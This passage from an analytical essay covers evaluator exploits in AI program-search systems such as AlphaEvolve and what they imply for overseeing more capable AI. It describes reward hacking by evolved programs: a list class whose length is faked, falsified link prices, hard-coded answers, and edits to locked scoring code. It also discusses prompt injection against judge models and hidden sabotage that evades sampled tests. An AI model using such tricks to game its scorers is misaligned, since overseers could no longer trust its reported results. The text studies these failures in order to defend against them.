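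### Programs that misreport their results

An evaluator can also fail because it trusts information that the candidate supplies. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. One of them told the researchers that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. In Python, this takes three lines:

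```
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000000
```

A program can return a list whose length function gives 1,000,000 even when the list is empty. If the evaluator uses that length to count points and the score is the number of points, the program scores 1,000,000 without changing the evaluator's code.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a simpler omission. A language model stores data about each earlier word or word fragment in its input, and an eviction policy decides which data to keep when memory is limited. The evaluator did not check the length of the policy's list of items to keep, so a policy could do better by keeping more than permitted. The researchers added the check, corrected the evolved programs and ran the tests again.

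In Cloudcast, one of the tasks in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, a program plans how to send data across a network at low cost. The simulator calculated the cost from the network data in the submitted plan instead of the data in the task, so a plan could, for example, use a link that costs 9 cents per gigabyte but list its price as 1 cent. Running the plan again would give the same false cost, so detecting the exploit requires comparing the plan's data with the original network.

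Other programs contain the answers to the test cases. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a search that evolved the instructions and tools given to a language model for repairing insecure code. One evolved version used an exploit to score a perfect 100 on 30 tasks, where the original had scored 46.7. In other runs, the evolved programs hard-coded the type of bug in the search tasks. Testing on tasks not used in the search exposes such programs.

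### Exact and interval arithmetic

An evaluator that uses exact arithmetic doesn't need tolerances. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues had to find the last point where a function changes sign. They wrote two evaluators, a fast one that used rounded numbers and a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. Each function was a polynomial multiplied by e<sup>−πx²</sup>, which is always positive, so only the polynomial determines the sign. Computer algebra can count and locate a polynomial's roots with exact fractions.

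Exact arithmetic can limit what a search finds. To count the cases where a point lies on a line, the researchers used only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes, which excludes some arrangements. The matrix multiplication evaluator imposes a similar limit by rounding weights before its exact test.

Interval arithmetic can deal with quantities that have no exact representation. It replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit, and every calculation with one on the limits:

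[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

The product of the intervals [a, b] and [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. The computer rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the true value always lies inside the result.

Interval arithmetic can prove a condition for infinitely many points. To show that x² − x + 1 is positive for every x between 0 and 1, an evaluator can split the range in half. For x in [0, 0.5], x² lies in [0, 0.25], so the expression lies in [0.5, 1.25]. For x in [0.5, 1], it lies in [0.25, 1.5]. Both lower limits are positive, which completes the proof. For cos(2πx) − 0.5 on [0, 1], the method gives [−1.5, 0.5], and no way of splitting the range would make all the lower limits positive. The evaluator would therefore reject this function, even though it had passed at every whole number.

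Interval arithmetic can show that two numbers differ but not that they are equal, because numbers in overlapping intervals may still be different. It could rule out the false hexagon but could not confirm a true solution to the polygon problem. The same limit applies to the seven cylinders, whose axes must be exactly 2 apart. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with a total error of about 10<sup>−23</sup>, but a separate theorem would have to show that an exact arrangement exists nearby. Other mathematicians had already proved this way that seven cylinders are possible.

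### Worst-case bounds

A conservative evaluator assumes the least favourable value for anything it has not measured. The triangle density problem shows the difference this makes. A network's *edge density* is the share of pairs of points that are connected, and its *triangle density* is the share of triples in which all three pairs are connected. The problem asks for the lowest possible triangle density at each edge density.

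AlphaEvolve had to return 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network's two densities as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and used the area under the lines as the score, with smaller areas being better. Mathematicians already knew the true curve, and AlphaEvolve achieved an area smaller than the one under it.

Two valid networks are enough to produce the error. If the points form two equal groups with connections only between the groups, the edge density is 1/2 and there are no triangles. With three equal groups, the edge density is 2/3 and the triangle density is 2/9, or about 0.222. Halfway between these two edge densities, at 7/12, the straight line gives a triangle density of 0.111, but every network with that edge density has a triangle density of at least about 0.119. The true curve bulges upwards between the two points, and AlphaEvolve chose its points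 so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible.

The researchers replaced the lines with two safe estimates. Removing connections never creates triangles, so a network's triangle density is also an upper limit on the minimum at all lower edge densities. Adding connections raises the minimum triangle density by at most three times the increase in edge density. At an edge density of 7/12, the three-group network gives a limit of 0.222 and the two-group network gives 3 × 1/12 = 0.25, so the evaluator uses the lower limit, 0.222. This is well above the true value, but the method never gives an estimate below the true value, and the gap shrinks as the points get closer together. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

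A worst-case bound can also turn a sampled test into a proof. In another problem, the evaluator estimated the highest absolute value M that a polynomial reaches on a circle of radius 1 by checking K evenly spaced points. The researchers later checked the best polynomials on finer grids, which makes an error less likely but does not exclude it. A theorem by the mathematician Sergei Bernstein does. It says that a polynomial of degree n can change at a rate of at most nM along the circle. No point is more than π/K from a sampled one, so if m is the highest sampled value,

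M ≤ m + (π/K) × nM

For a polynomial of degree 100 and 10,000 sampled points, M is therefore less than 3.3% above m. An evaluator that used this upper bound instead of m would be safe.

For the moving sofa, the team counted only the parts of the shape that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. If a point of the sofa travels at most 0.01 between two checked positions, it is always within 0.005 of where it was at one of them. A point that is at least 0.005 from the wall at both positions therefore cannot pass through the wall in between.

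Georgiev and colleagues used this approach for a three-dimensional version, in which an object has to get around two turns in different planes. They divided the path into very small movements and represented the object as a cloud of points, because standard software for intersecting solid shapes was too slow and accumulated errors they could not control. They estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's object at 1.84 but can prove only 1.81. The proven figure is still higher than their estimates for the two previous candidates, 1.74 and 1.77.

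### Isolated programs and locked scorers

Better mathematics does not help if a candidate can interfere with the evaluator. An evaluator can protect itself by running the candidate as a separate process and accepting only plain data from it:

```
function score(program, task):          # the program can't edit this
    start program in a separate process,
        with limits on time and memory
    text = what the program printed
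    answer = text read as a plain list of numbers
    if answer is unreadable or breaks any rule of the task:
        return INVALID
    return cost of answer, calculated from the task's own data
```

The list with a false length would fail here because the evaluator builds its own list from the printed numbers. The rule check would stop an eviction policy that kept too much data, and the last line would stop a plan with false prices. The limits protect the evaluator from programs that never finish or use up the machine's memory.

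Candidate programs must also be unable to change the scorer. AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function. OpenEvolve, an open-source alternative, marks the part of a program that the language model may edit. However, the study of eviction policies found that OpenEvolve did not enforce these marks when it applied the model's edits. The standard prompt did not mention them either. One of the later high-scoring programs had altered code that the researchers meant to lock, so they discarded it and reported an earlier one, which had left that code intact only by chance. A system can enforce the limit by copying only the permitted part of each new program into a clean copy of the original.

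*Evo-Bench* (2026) tests language models that improve the software around other models. The improving model can read test results and expected answers, because it needs them to diagnose failures, but it can write only to its own workspace, and the scoring code runs outside that workspace. The benchmark also has to prevent models from looking up its answers on the web, but switching off web access would make its search tasks impossible. In 2026, AI agents under test also looked for information about their scorer outside the test environment, and protecting the scorer from changes does not prevent this.

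### A fast evolved verifier and a slow final check

A slow but reliable evaluator can limit a search to a few candidates. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to find small structures used to prove limits on how well efficient algorithms can solve certain problems. One problem is to divide the points of a network into k groups with as many connections as possible between different groups.

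Checking such a structure can mean trying every possible division. Even 20 points can be divided into four groups in 4<sup>20</sup> ways, or about 1.1 trillion. The researchers therefore also used AlphaEvolve to evolve a much faster verifier. The search used the fast verifier, and the original slow one checked the final structures.

Running the slow check only on the final candidate saves time. If the check takes an hour, running it on 10,000 candidates would take more than a year.

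The fast verifier also came from a search, so it may contain an exploit. For example, a program that skips some divisions would run faster and could still agree with the slow verifier on every test case. Agreement on typical structures would also be weak evidence that the fast verifier is correct, because the second search looks for the structures with the highest scores, including any that the fast verifier wrongly approves. The final check covers every structure that the researchers want to publish, so an error in the fast verifier can waste computing time or hide a good structure, but it cannot produce a false result.

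The final check works best if it shares as little as possible with the first. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues measured the area of overlapping triangles with a geometry library, then confirmed the results by sampling points. A mistake in the library would be unlikely to affect the sampling in the same way.

### Language models that look for exploits

Some systems use a language model to inspect the experiment or the candidates. Bäuerle and colleagues describe a "critique agent" in AlphaEvolve's interface that scans a new experiment for known weaknesses before the search begins. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, starts a separate agent after each successful evaluation to read the program and judge whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper does not use flagged programs as parents.

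Such a reviewer can notice exploits that nobody anticipated, but it also makes a language model part of the evaluator again. The search then favours programs that the reviewer does not flag, which may include exploits it fails to recognise. The guards in the logic puzzle are an extreme example of this. A reviewer is therefore useful alongside a strict check but is a poor replacement for one.

### How often searches exploit their evaluators

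Nobody has published a general rate of evaluator exploits. Bäuerle and colleagues call them "a frequent failure pattern" in AlphaEvolve but do not say how many of the more than 2,300 experiments their participants ran had one. They found that exploits were still common after they introduced the critique agent. The mathematicians often ran a short experiment first, looked at what went wrong and restarted with a corrected evaluator. Google researchers went through a similar cycle in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes a search through about 2,500 designs for small classifiers that read a model's internal signals. They list unintentional reward hacking, another term for exploiting the evaluator, among the problems they had to deal with.

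*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* reports that three of its five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The other two, for circle packing and a problem about placing points, check the submitted object directly and serve as controls. This fits the pattern in AlphaEvolve's mathematical work, but five tasks are too few to estimate how often evaluators are faulty.

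*SpecBench* (2026) measures a "hacking rate" for code that language models improve step by step. It counts a case as hacking if the program gets faster on the public test but not on a private one, or fails the private one. This measure is easy to automate, but it would also count a program that ordinary timing variation made 1% faster on the public test and 1% slower on the private one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, argues against combining different kinds of reward hacking into a single rate. It recommends that researchers report how many runs they made, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

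Developers reported most of the documented cases themselves, and in most of them a person noticed the problem and then repaired the evaluator. The known cases are probably biased towards those that were easy to detect. The triangle score was better than the proven optimum, and Sakana AI had published its kernels for anyone to test. The best Cloudcast result was much less conspicuous, because removing the exploit reduced it only from 1.08 to 1.05 and the higher figure would not have looked impossible.

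## What made these problems checkable and what people still supplied

People can repair a faulty evaluator only if they can state exactly what a good answer is, and for many research questions nobody can. The four systems worked on problems that people had selected, and often reformulated, so that a program could score the answers.

### Conditions that the cases share

According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, FunSearch works best on problems with an efficient evaluator, a score that measures how much a candidate improves instead of only whether it passes, and a program skeleton with one separate part for the search to rewrite.

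Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) makes a similar argument about training AI systems. Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks, such as Sudoku puzzles, are much easier to check than to do. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. NOTA6's *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the post, lists Wei's five conditions for easy checking: the task has an objective answer, a check takes seconds, a computer can check many answers at once, the result contains little noise, and the reward is continuous, so it can rank answers.

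The four systems meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | Yes | Yes for three to five numbers, slower from six | Within about 20 minutes | Sometimes hours |
| Objective test of validity | Exact | Exact for fixed-length sorts, sampled for VarInt | Exact for sets of points | Differs by problem |
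| Graded score | Number of multiplications | Correctly sorted elements, then length or speed | Size of the set, or bins used | Chosen by the user |
| Little noise | Yes, except when timing | Yes, except when timing | Yes, but bin counts depend on the sample lists | Yes with exact arithmetic, no when a language model helps to score |
| Separate part to rewrite | No | No | Yes | Optional |

A skeleton isn't essential, since AlphaTensor and AlphaDev build their answers from scratch. Romera-Paredes and colleagues require only an evaluator and a starting program, which can be trivial. They recommend a skeleton because the language model then doesn't have to rewrite code that people already know how to write, and has fewer chances to break that code.

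A search that tries more candidates needs faster checks. FunSearch drew about a million samples from its model and typically ran 150 evaluators in parallel. If every check took 20 minutes, those evaluators would need about three months. They would need about 11 hours for a search with 5,000 samples, which is closer to AlphaEvolve's scale. Running many checks at once also saves time. On the first autocorrelation problem, Georgiev and colleagues beat the published record much sooner with 20 parallel threads than with two, but used more calls to the language model in total.

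### Why finding is harder than checking

Computer scientists describe this asymmetry with the complexity class NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. In polynomial time, the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A completed Sudoku grid, for example, is a certificate that the puzzle has a solution.

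Another example is whether a graph on 50 vertices can have 175 edges but no triangles or four-cycles. It can, and the Hoffman–Singleton graph is a certificate that a short program can check. A graph with 50 vertices and 176 edges must contain a triangle or a four-cycle, but proving this takes an argument that covers every such graph, not a single example.

A short argument shows that a 50-vertex graph without triangles or four-cycles has at most 175 edges. Any vertex in such a graph, its neighbours, and their other neighbours are all different vertices, so the degrees of its neighbours (the number of edges at each) add up to at most 49. Adding these totals for all 50 vertices counts each vertex's degree once for each of its neighbours, which gives the sum of the squares of the degrees. The average square is therefore at most 49, so the average degree is at most 7 and the graph has at most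 50 × 7 / 2 = 175 edges. A generator and an evaluator could have found a graph with 175 edges, but people had to supply the argument that no such graph has more.

Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method can solve NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP, but nobody has proved this. Romera-Paredes and colleagues use these problems as an example of the gap between solving a problem and checking a solution. NP describes how the work grows with the size of a problem, so it does not strictly apply to a single case such as 4×4 matrices. Small cases of an NP-complete problem are also not necessarily hard.

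The running time of some useful evaluators grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the candidate. In the Ring Loading Problem, which comes from communication network design, a candidate is a list of pairs of non-negative numbers (u, v) with u + v at most 1. An opponent picks either v or −u from each pair. Each position in the list then has a total, which is the sum of the picks up to that position minus the sum of the picks after it. The opponent tries to keep every total close to zero, and the candidate is good if every choice of picks leaves at least one total far from zero.

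AlphaEvolve found a list of 15 pairs that raised the proven lower bound from 1.1 to 1.119. To check a list, the evaluator has to try every way of picking one member from each pair, which is 32,768 combinations for 15 pairs and would be about 10<sup>15</sup> for 50. The problem was checkable in practice because a short list was enough to improve the bound.

### Deciding validity and guiding the search

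An evaluator has to check whether a finished candidate is valid and rank imperfect candidates so that the search can improve them. A problem can allow one of these tasks without the other.

In theorem proving, for example, Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but it rejects a proof with one small gap just as it rejects nonsense. Romera-Paredes and colleagues placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because they saw no clear way to give partial proofs a rich enough score. They contrasted it with MAX-SAT, where the task is to satisfy as many logical conditions as possible and the number satisfied is a natural score.

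This limit applies to searches that work by improving a score, and other kinds of AI systems have since overcome it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports on First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave AI models a week to solve ten research-level questions. They solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

Tao describes AlphaEvolve as a variant of traditional optimisation tools, which search for the input with the best score. These tools work well when small changes to a candidate produce small changes in its score. In the problem of the seven touching cylinders, counting the pairs that touch would give the search almost no guidance, as would counting valid spheres in the kissing problem. Cylinders touch only if their axes are exactly 2 apart, which almost never happens, so nearly every arrangement would score zero.

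Georgiev and colleagues instead used a continuous loss, the sum of (2 − d)<sup>2</sup> over all pairs, where d is the distance between two axes. A pair at a distance of 2.5 adds 0.25 to the loss and a pair at 2.1 adds only 0.01, so the loss falls as the distances approach 2. They found that this made the search faster and more successful, and AlphaEvolve reached its nearly perfect arrangement in two hours. An earlier team had needed about four months of processor time for one solution, but it also proved that an exact arrangement exists.

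With eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve could not get the loss below 0.003, possibly because the problem has more equations than unknowns. Since moving or rotating the whole arrangement changes nothing, n cylinders have 4n − 6 adjustable numbers, while n(n − 1)/2 distances between axes must equal 2. This gives 22 unknowns and 21 equations for seven cylinders, but 26 unknowns and 28 equations for eight. A system with more equations than unknowns usually has no solution, but the question for eight cylinders is still open.

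A score close to the target doesn't mean that the target is attainable. In 1935 Paul Erdős and George Szekeres asked how many points in the plane, with no three in a line, guarantee a convex polygon with k corners. AlphaEvolve looked for 65 points with no convex octagon, which would have improved the known bound. The score was the number of convex octagons, and the search reduced it to one. The search also reached a score of one for 17 points and convex hexagons, where mathematicians have proved that zero is impossible.

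AlphaEvolve did less well on a problem from analytic number theory, which uses calculus to study whole numbers, even though the score was graded. The prime number theorem implies that the number of primes up to x, divided by x/log x, approaches 1 as x grows. In the 19th century Pafnuty Chebyshev developed a more elementary method that proves weaker bounds. The method assigns weights to finitely many whole numbers, and if the weights meet certain conditions, a formula turns them into a lower bound on the ratio. Georgiev and colleagues cite about 0.9926 as the best bound from this method, while AlphaEvolve reached only 0.938.

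This test was deliberately hard because the prompt did not identify the problem and included only a hint that the hidden scoring function had something to do with number theory. AlphaEvolve still recognised that the Möbius function, which good weights resemble, was important. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on such problems with a full description.

The researchers did not describe any such handicap for a problem about polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1. AlphaEvolve's results looked comparable to some earlier ones up to about degree 40 but got worse at higher degrees. This may be partly because a coefficient can only switch between 1 and −1, so the search cannot make arbitrarily small changes.

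### Choosing and restating the problems

Davis notes that Terence Tao, Jordan Ellenberg and Javier Gómez-Serrano, all established mathematicians, suggested the mathematical problems in the AlphaEvolve white paper. Goran Žužić suggested the Ring Loading Problem and supplied its scoring code.

A clear mathematical question is often a poor specification for a search. Bäuerle and colleagues report that Google experts spent many months working out which formulations suited AlphaEvolve. For kissing numbers, search mode worked better than asking for the points directly. The researchers built this knowledge into an assistant that helps users set up experiments. In internal tests, the users' first descriptions and the assistant's first setups were sometimes wrong, often because the descriptions left out details.

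The outside mathematicians in the study ran an average of about 200 experiments each. Bäuerle and colleagues use "intentmaking" for how people discover what they want to ask by seeing what the search does with their first attempt. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers were assessing their own interface, so it cannot show how much the interface helped. It is better evidence that formulating a problem takes repeated work, even for experts with specialised tools.

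AlphaEvolve occasionally corrected a specification. Georgiev and colleagues were studying an inequality between the sizes of a polynomial's roots and those of its critical points, for polynomials whose roots sum to zero. They thought they knew exactly which constants made the inequality true and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by ruling out all the others. It could not rule out some of them. For polynomials of degree 5, for example, one constant could apparently be as low as 0.543, while the researchers had expected a minimum of 0.6.

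The researchers then found their mistake. The value of 0.6 would be necessary only if five real roots could all have the same absolute value, but five such numbers cannot add up to zero. The mathematician Tang later proved the improved inequalities. The evaluator could expose the error because it scored the polynomials directly, and its scores did not depend on what the researchers believed the answer to be.

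### Hints and expert advice

The two-dimensional Nikodym experiment shows how much a single hint can matter. The researchers ran the same experiment with and without telling AlphaEvolve that smaller sets were possible. For q = 101<sup>2</sup>, and ignoring constant factors, its constructions leave out about 94,000 points of the plane without the hint and about 1.03 million with it.

In that case the hint came from a published theorem, but a guess can also help. The researchers behind PatternBoost, an earlier AI search method, had looked for the largest set of points on a 64×64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle, and found one with 110 points. The best sets they knew had 28 points on a 16×16 grid and 56 on a 32×32 grid, so they guessed that 112 was possible, but they could not find such a set in many months of trying.

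Georgiev and colleagues studied the earlier sets and told AlphaEvolve that the best one was probably close to symmetrical, with its axes slightly off centre and most points near the edge. AlphaEvolve found a set of 112 points after a few days. A program checks the set by confirming that each point's squared distances to the other 111 points, which are whole numbers, are all different.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better with expert users, but they give no figures and do not describe a controlled test. Better prompts may not explain the whole difference, since experts may also write better evaluators or notice sooner when a run is going wrong. They also found that AlphaEvolve tends to get the most out of the advice it receives without departing far from it, so poor advice would hurt its results.

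Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that encouragement such as "You can do this" also seemed to help, though the team did not know why.

Results published by Gideoni and colleagues in 2026 also suggest that the formulation matters a great deal. Their simple procedures used no evolutionary search but matched or beat AlphaEvolve on some problems that people had already put into a form that a program could score. The procedures did poorly on kissing numbers, which shows that the search method can still matter when the formulation is good.

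### Were the results beyond human reach?

An evaluator does not test whether a discovery is new to people, or the stronger claim that no person could have made it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes stating both what the evidence supports and the stronger claim that it does not support. For systems such as AlphaEvolve, a passing check supports the claim that a candidate meets the stated constraints, but it does not automatically provide an explanation.

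By Quanta Magazine's count, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems in the paper by Georgiev and colleagues, matched it for 36 and fell short for eight. The matches cannot show that AlphaEvolve went beyond what people can do, because people had already reached those results.

An improvement is stronger evidence when people had already tried hard to solve the problem. The improved bound on the cap set capacity, the largest gain in 20 years, is a strong case because Tao once described the cap set problem as perhaps his favourite open question. The set of 112 points on the grid is another, because researchers had been looking for that result. By contrast, AlphaEvolve increased the largest known set in an 8×8×8 grid with no five points on a sphere or plane from 22 points to 23. The earlier record came from an AI-assisted computer search, so we learn little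 from the new one about what people could have found.

A result that beats a long-standing record may still have been within people's reach. People improved AlphaEvolve's result on sums and differences within weeks, and Kaporin had announced a 48-multiplication scheme before AlphaEvolve's appeared. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could probably have obtained any one of the 67 results with a few months of work. He and his colleagues were not experts in many of the fields, but they took a day or two to get each comparable result.

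The stronger claim is therefore about speed and breadth. Earlier work on the Ring Loading Problem involved checking hundreds of millions of carefully structured cases. Georgiev and colleagues say that a clever human-written program could eventually have found AlphaEvolve's list, but that their own effort took hours instead of weeks. Nobody has tested their estimates of what people would have needed by giving the same problems to experts without AlphaEvolve.

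### Ernest Davis's criticism

Davis, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, doubted in June 2025 that AlphaEvolve's mathematical records were important. He pointed out that going from 592 to 593 spheres in 11 dimensions closes only 0.36% of the gap to the proven upper limit. Mikhail Ganzhinov had reached 592 in a 26-page general study of geometric symmetries that spends one paragraph on the 11-dimensional case. Davis considered Ganzhinov's approach more interesting and more likely to lead to further results than AlphaEvolve's more arbitrary one.

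He also criticised Google DeepMind for describing only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve had improved known results, out of more than 50. He wanted to know how much human time, how many attempts and how much computing the results had taken.

Georgiev and colleagues answered part of this five months later. They described all 67 problems they tried, including the failures, and gave typical setup times and some costs. But they did not report the number of attempts and hours of human work for each problem. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models in general are having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

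A result from October 2025 is the best reply to Davis's doubts about importance. Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three other mathematicians were studying the possible orders of a deck of cards. These orders can be drawn as a network, with arrows for swaps of two cards. The *interval* between two orders contains everything on the paths from one to the other, and a number called the d-invariant measures how complex its structure is. The mathematicians wanted intervals with large d-invariants, and AlphaEvolve searched for them overnight.

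AlphaEvolve produced a program of about 50 lines. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two, such as 16. The group then found that the intervals the program produced were enormous hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of a cube. Williamson said the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose".

Georgiev and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to look for pairs of random numbers that give lower bounds in a problem called the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture. Its best examples resembled bell curves restricted to whole numbers, which led the researchers to a general theorem about how the bounds behave. They proved the theorem themselves.

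Both results are much more than slight improvements on a record, but they also support Davis's view that understanding matters more than the score. AlphaEvolve's score in the card problem measured the d-invariant and did not reward hypercubes. The discovery depended on mathematicians who read the program and recognised what it was doing.

A score can even favour the wrong idea. The Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Terence Tao* gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of circular orbits around the Sun at first made worse predictions than the theory it eventually replaced. A search that kept only the most accurate model would have discarded his.

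Davis was impressed by AlphaEvolve's engineering results at Google and by its work on many more problems than FunSearch. But he objected to a *Nature* headline that called it "general-purpose", because he considered the range of suitable problems remarkably narrow. The later paper by Georgiev and colleagues covers more areas of mathematics, but the range is still restricted. They could restate most of their 67 problems as finding a bound on some number, and in many cases AlphaEvolve was suited to finding only the upper or only the lower bound.

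## What the cases imply for overseeing other superhuman work

The four DeepMind systems suggest a hopeful argument about supervising AI systems that are more capable than people:

1. A generator produced results that the authors of its evaluator had not been able to produce.
2. The evaluator was ordinary code that its authors understood.
3. The evaluator still established that the results were correct.
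4. Supervisors therefore do not need to match a system's abilities to check its work.
5. People may therefore be able to supervise systems far more capable than themselves on other kinds of work too.

Step 1 is disputable, since experts could probably have obtained many of the results with a few months of work. But checking a 48-term matrix multiplication scheme takes 4,096 sums whether a student or a superhuman system found it.

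The argument depends on the move from step 4 to step 5, which assumes that people can write a check for other kinds of work that covers everything they care about. A program can check everything a mathematician wants from a large set of points with no three in a line, but people who want an AI system that never deceives its users have no definition of that goal that a program could test.

### Why motives matter for some checks and not for others

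Any candidate that passes an exact check has the required property, even if its generator was careless or trying to cause harm. Users therefore don't need to know anything about the generator.

A sampled test supports a weaker conclusion, which depends on the kind of mistake the generator makes. Suppose engineers test each new version of a program on 1,000 random inputs. Experience has taught them that one version in ten is faulty, and that faulty versions go wrong on at least 1% of inputs. A faulty version then passes every test with a probability of at most 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.000043. The chance that a version that passed is faulty is at most about

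(0.1 × 0.000043) / 0.9 ≈ 0.0000048

or roughly one in 200,000.

Both of the engineers' assumptions are about the generator, and neither would hold if it were trying to cause damage. It could write a version that goes wrong on a single secret input. A 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible values, so a billion random tests would have less than a one in ten billion chance of hitting the secret one. Nearly every sabotaged version would pass, so a pass would be almost no evidence that a version was safe.

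Measurements have the same weakness. A program's performance on past data is good evidence of its performance on future data only if nobody has arranged for it to behave differently on the future data.

### Results that would survive a deceptive generator

A useful question to ask about each case is whether the result would still be safe to use if the generator had tried to deceive its users. Few of the published results give any reason to suspect this, though AlphaEvolve's prompt injection in the logic puzzle came close. The answers show how much each result relies on trust in the generator:

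| Result | Check | Safe if the generator had tried to deceive? |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication schemes | Exact algebra | Yes, as far as correctness goes |
| Cap sets and the 593 spheres | Exact inspection of the object | Yes |
| Constructions with a numerical tolerance | Approximate inspection | No, because a false solution can hide within the tolerance |
| AlphaDev's fixed-length sorts | Every pattern of order | Yes, if the program uses only the permitted instructions |
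| AlphaDev's VarInt decoder | 80 test inputs | No |
| AlphaDev's hash function | Collisions on chosen data | No |
| Formal proofs | Lean | Yes, if people check the statement and definitions |
| Borg's scoring formula and the tile sizes | Correct by construction, then measured | Yes for correctness, only partly for efficiency |
| Attention code | Random inputs, then expert review | Only if the experts' review is sound |
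| The guards puzzle | Replies from a language model | No |

An evaluator's approval certifies only the property it checked. AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 schemes with 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, and a malicious generator could submit the one with the worst rounding errors. Correct schemes can differ a lot in rounding error. For 4,096×4,096 matrices, the error growth that Dumas and colleagues calculated for their 2025 scheme is about 50 times that of their 2026 variant, with inputs measured by their largest entry.

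A generator could also withhold a better result. If a system found a scheme with 47 multiplications for ordinary numbers but reported only one with 48, the reported scheme would still pass the check. Users could safely multiply matrices with it, but they could not treat the system's failure to report a better one as evidence that none exists.

Running the generator's code is a separate risk. A mathematician who wants only the 512-point cap set can keep the list of points and delete the program that produced it. But AlphaEvolve's evaluator has to run each candidate program to get its output, and a malicious program could attack the machine before the check begins. Even an exact check therefore needs the kind of isolation that stops programs from tampering with their scores.

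More effort could turn some of the other answers into a "yes". Five-byte VarInt inputs have 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible patterns. A processor core testing 100 million per second could check them all in about three hours, and the result would be a proof for inputs of that length. Many programs have far too many possible inputs for this, so someone has to reason about the code, as Google's experts did for the attention kernel.

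### Is checking generally easier than doing?

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking work is easier than producing it in most areas of life. He wanted to build an AI system just good enough to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. People could then focus on evaluating its research, which he considered much easier than doing it themselves.

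His examples go well beyond mathematics. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could not compete in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers judge their staff with far less effort than the work takes.

Peer review is the closest example to alignment research. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of them.

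Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite the same kind of experiment as evidence that peer review is a weak measure of quality. They report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. That is compatible with two committees disagreeing on 23% of papers. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, the first accepts and the second rejects 11.5% of all papers, which is 46% of the papers the first accepts. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, compared with 77% here, so the reviewers did considerably better than chance but were far from reliable.

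Leike also argues that if alignment research were as hard to evaluate as to produce, human researchers would have the same problem, because a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. This argument is weaker when the generator is deceptive, because researchers can usually assume that their colleagues are not trying to fool them.

He acknowledges that evaluating something is sometimes harder than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a piece of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Inputs designed by an adversary may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For example, an AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible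 would miss it. If reviewers suspect code is dangerous, they cannot run it to see what happens, and rewriting it may be easier than finding the flaw.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth treats the question of how easy it is to check solutions as a major source of disagreement about AI. He attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, the view that checking is generally easy, and writes that if this were true, delegating work would be viable in a deep, general sense.

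Wentworth has argued that the gap between solving and checking in NP does not show that solutions are easy to check elsewhere, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

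Supervisors can avoid some of these cases by asking for evidence along with the answer. For example, nobody knows an efficient way to confirm that a given 600-digit number is the product of exactly two primes. If the generator supplies the two primes, a computer can confirm that they are prime and multiply them in a fraction of a second. Supervisors can likewise reject any program whose behaviour they cannot establish and ask for a simpler one.

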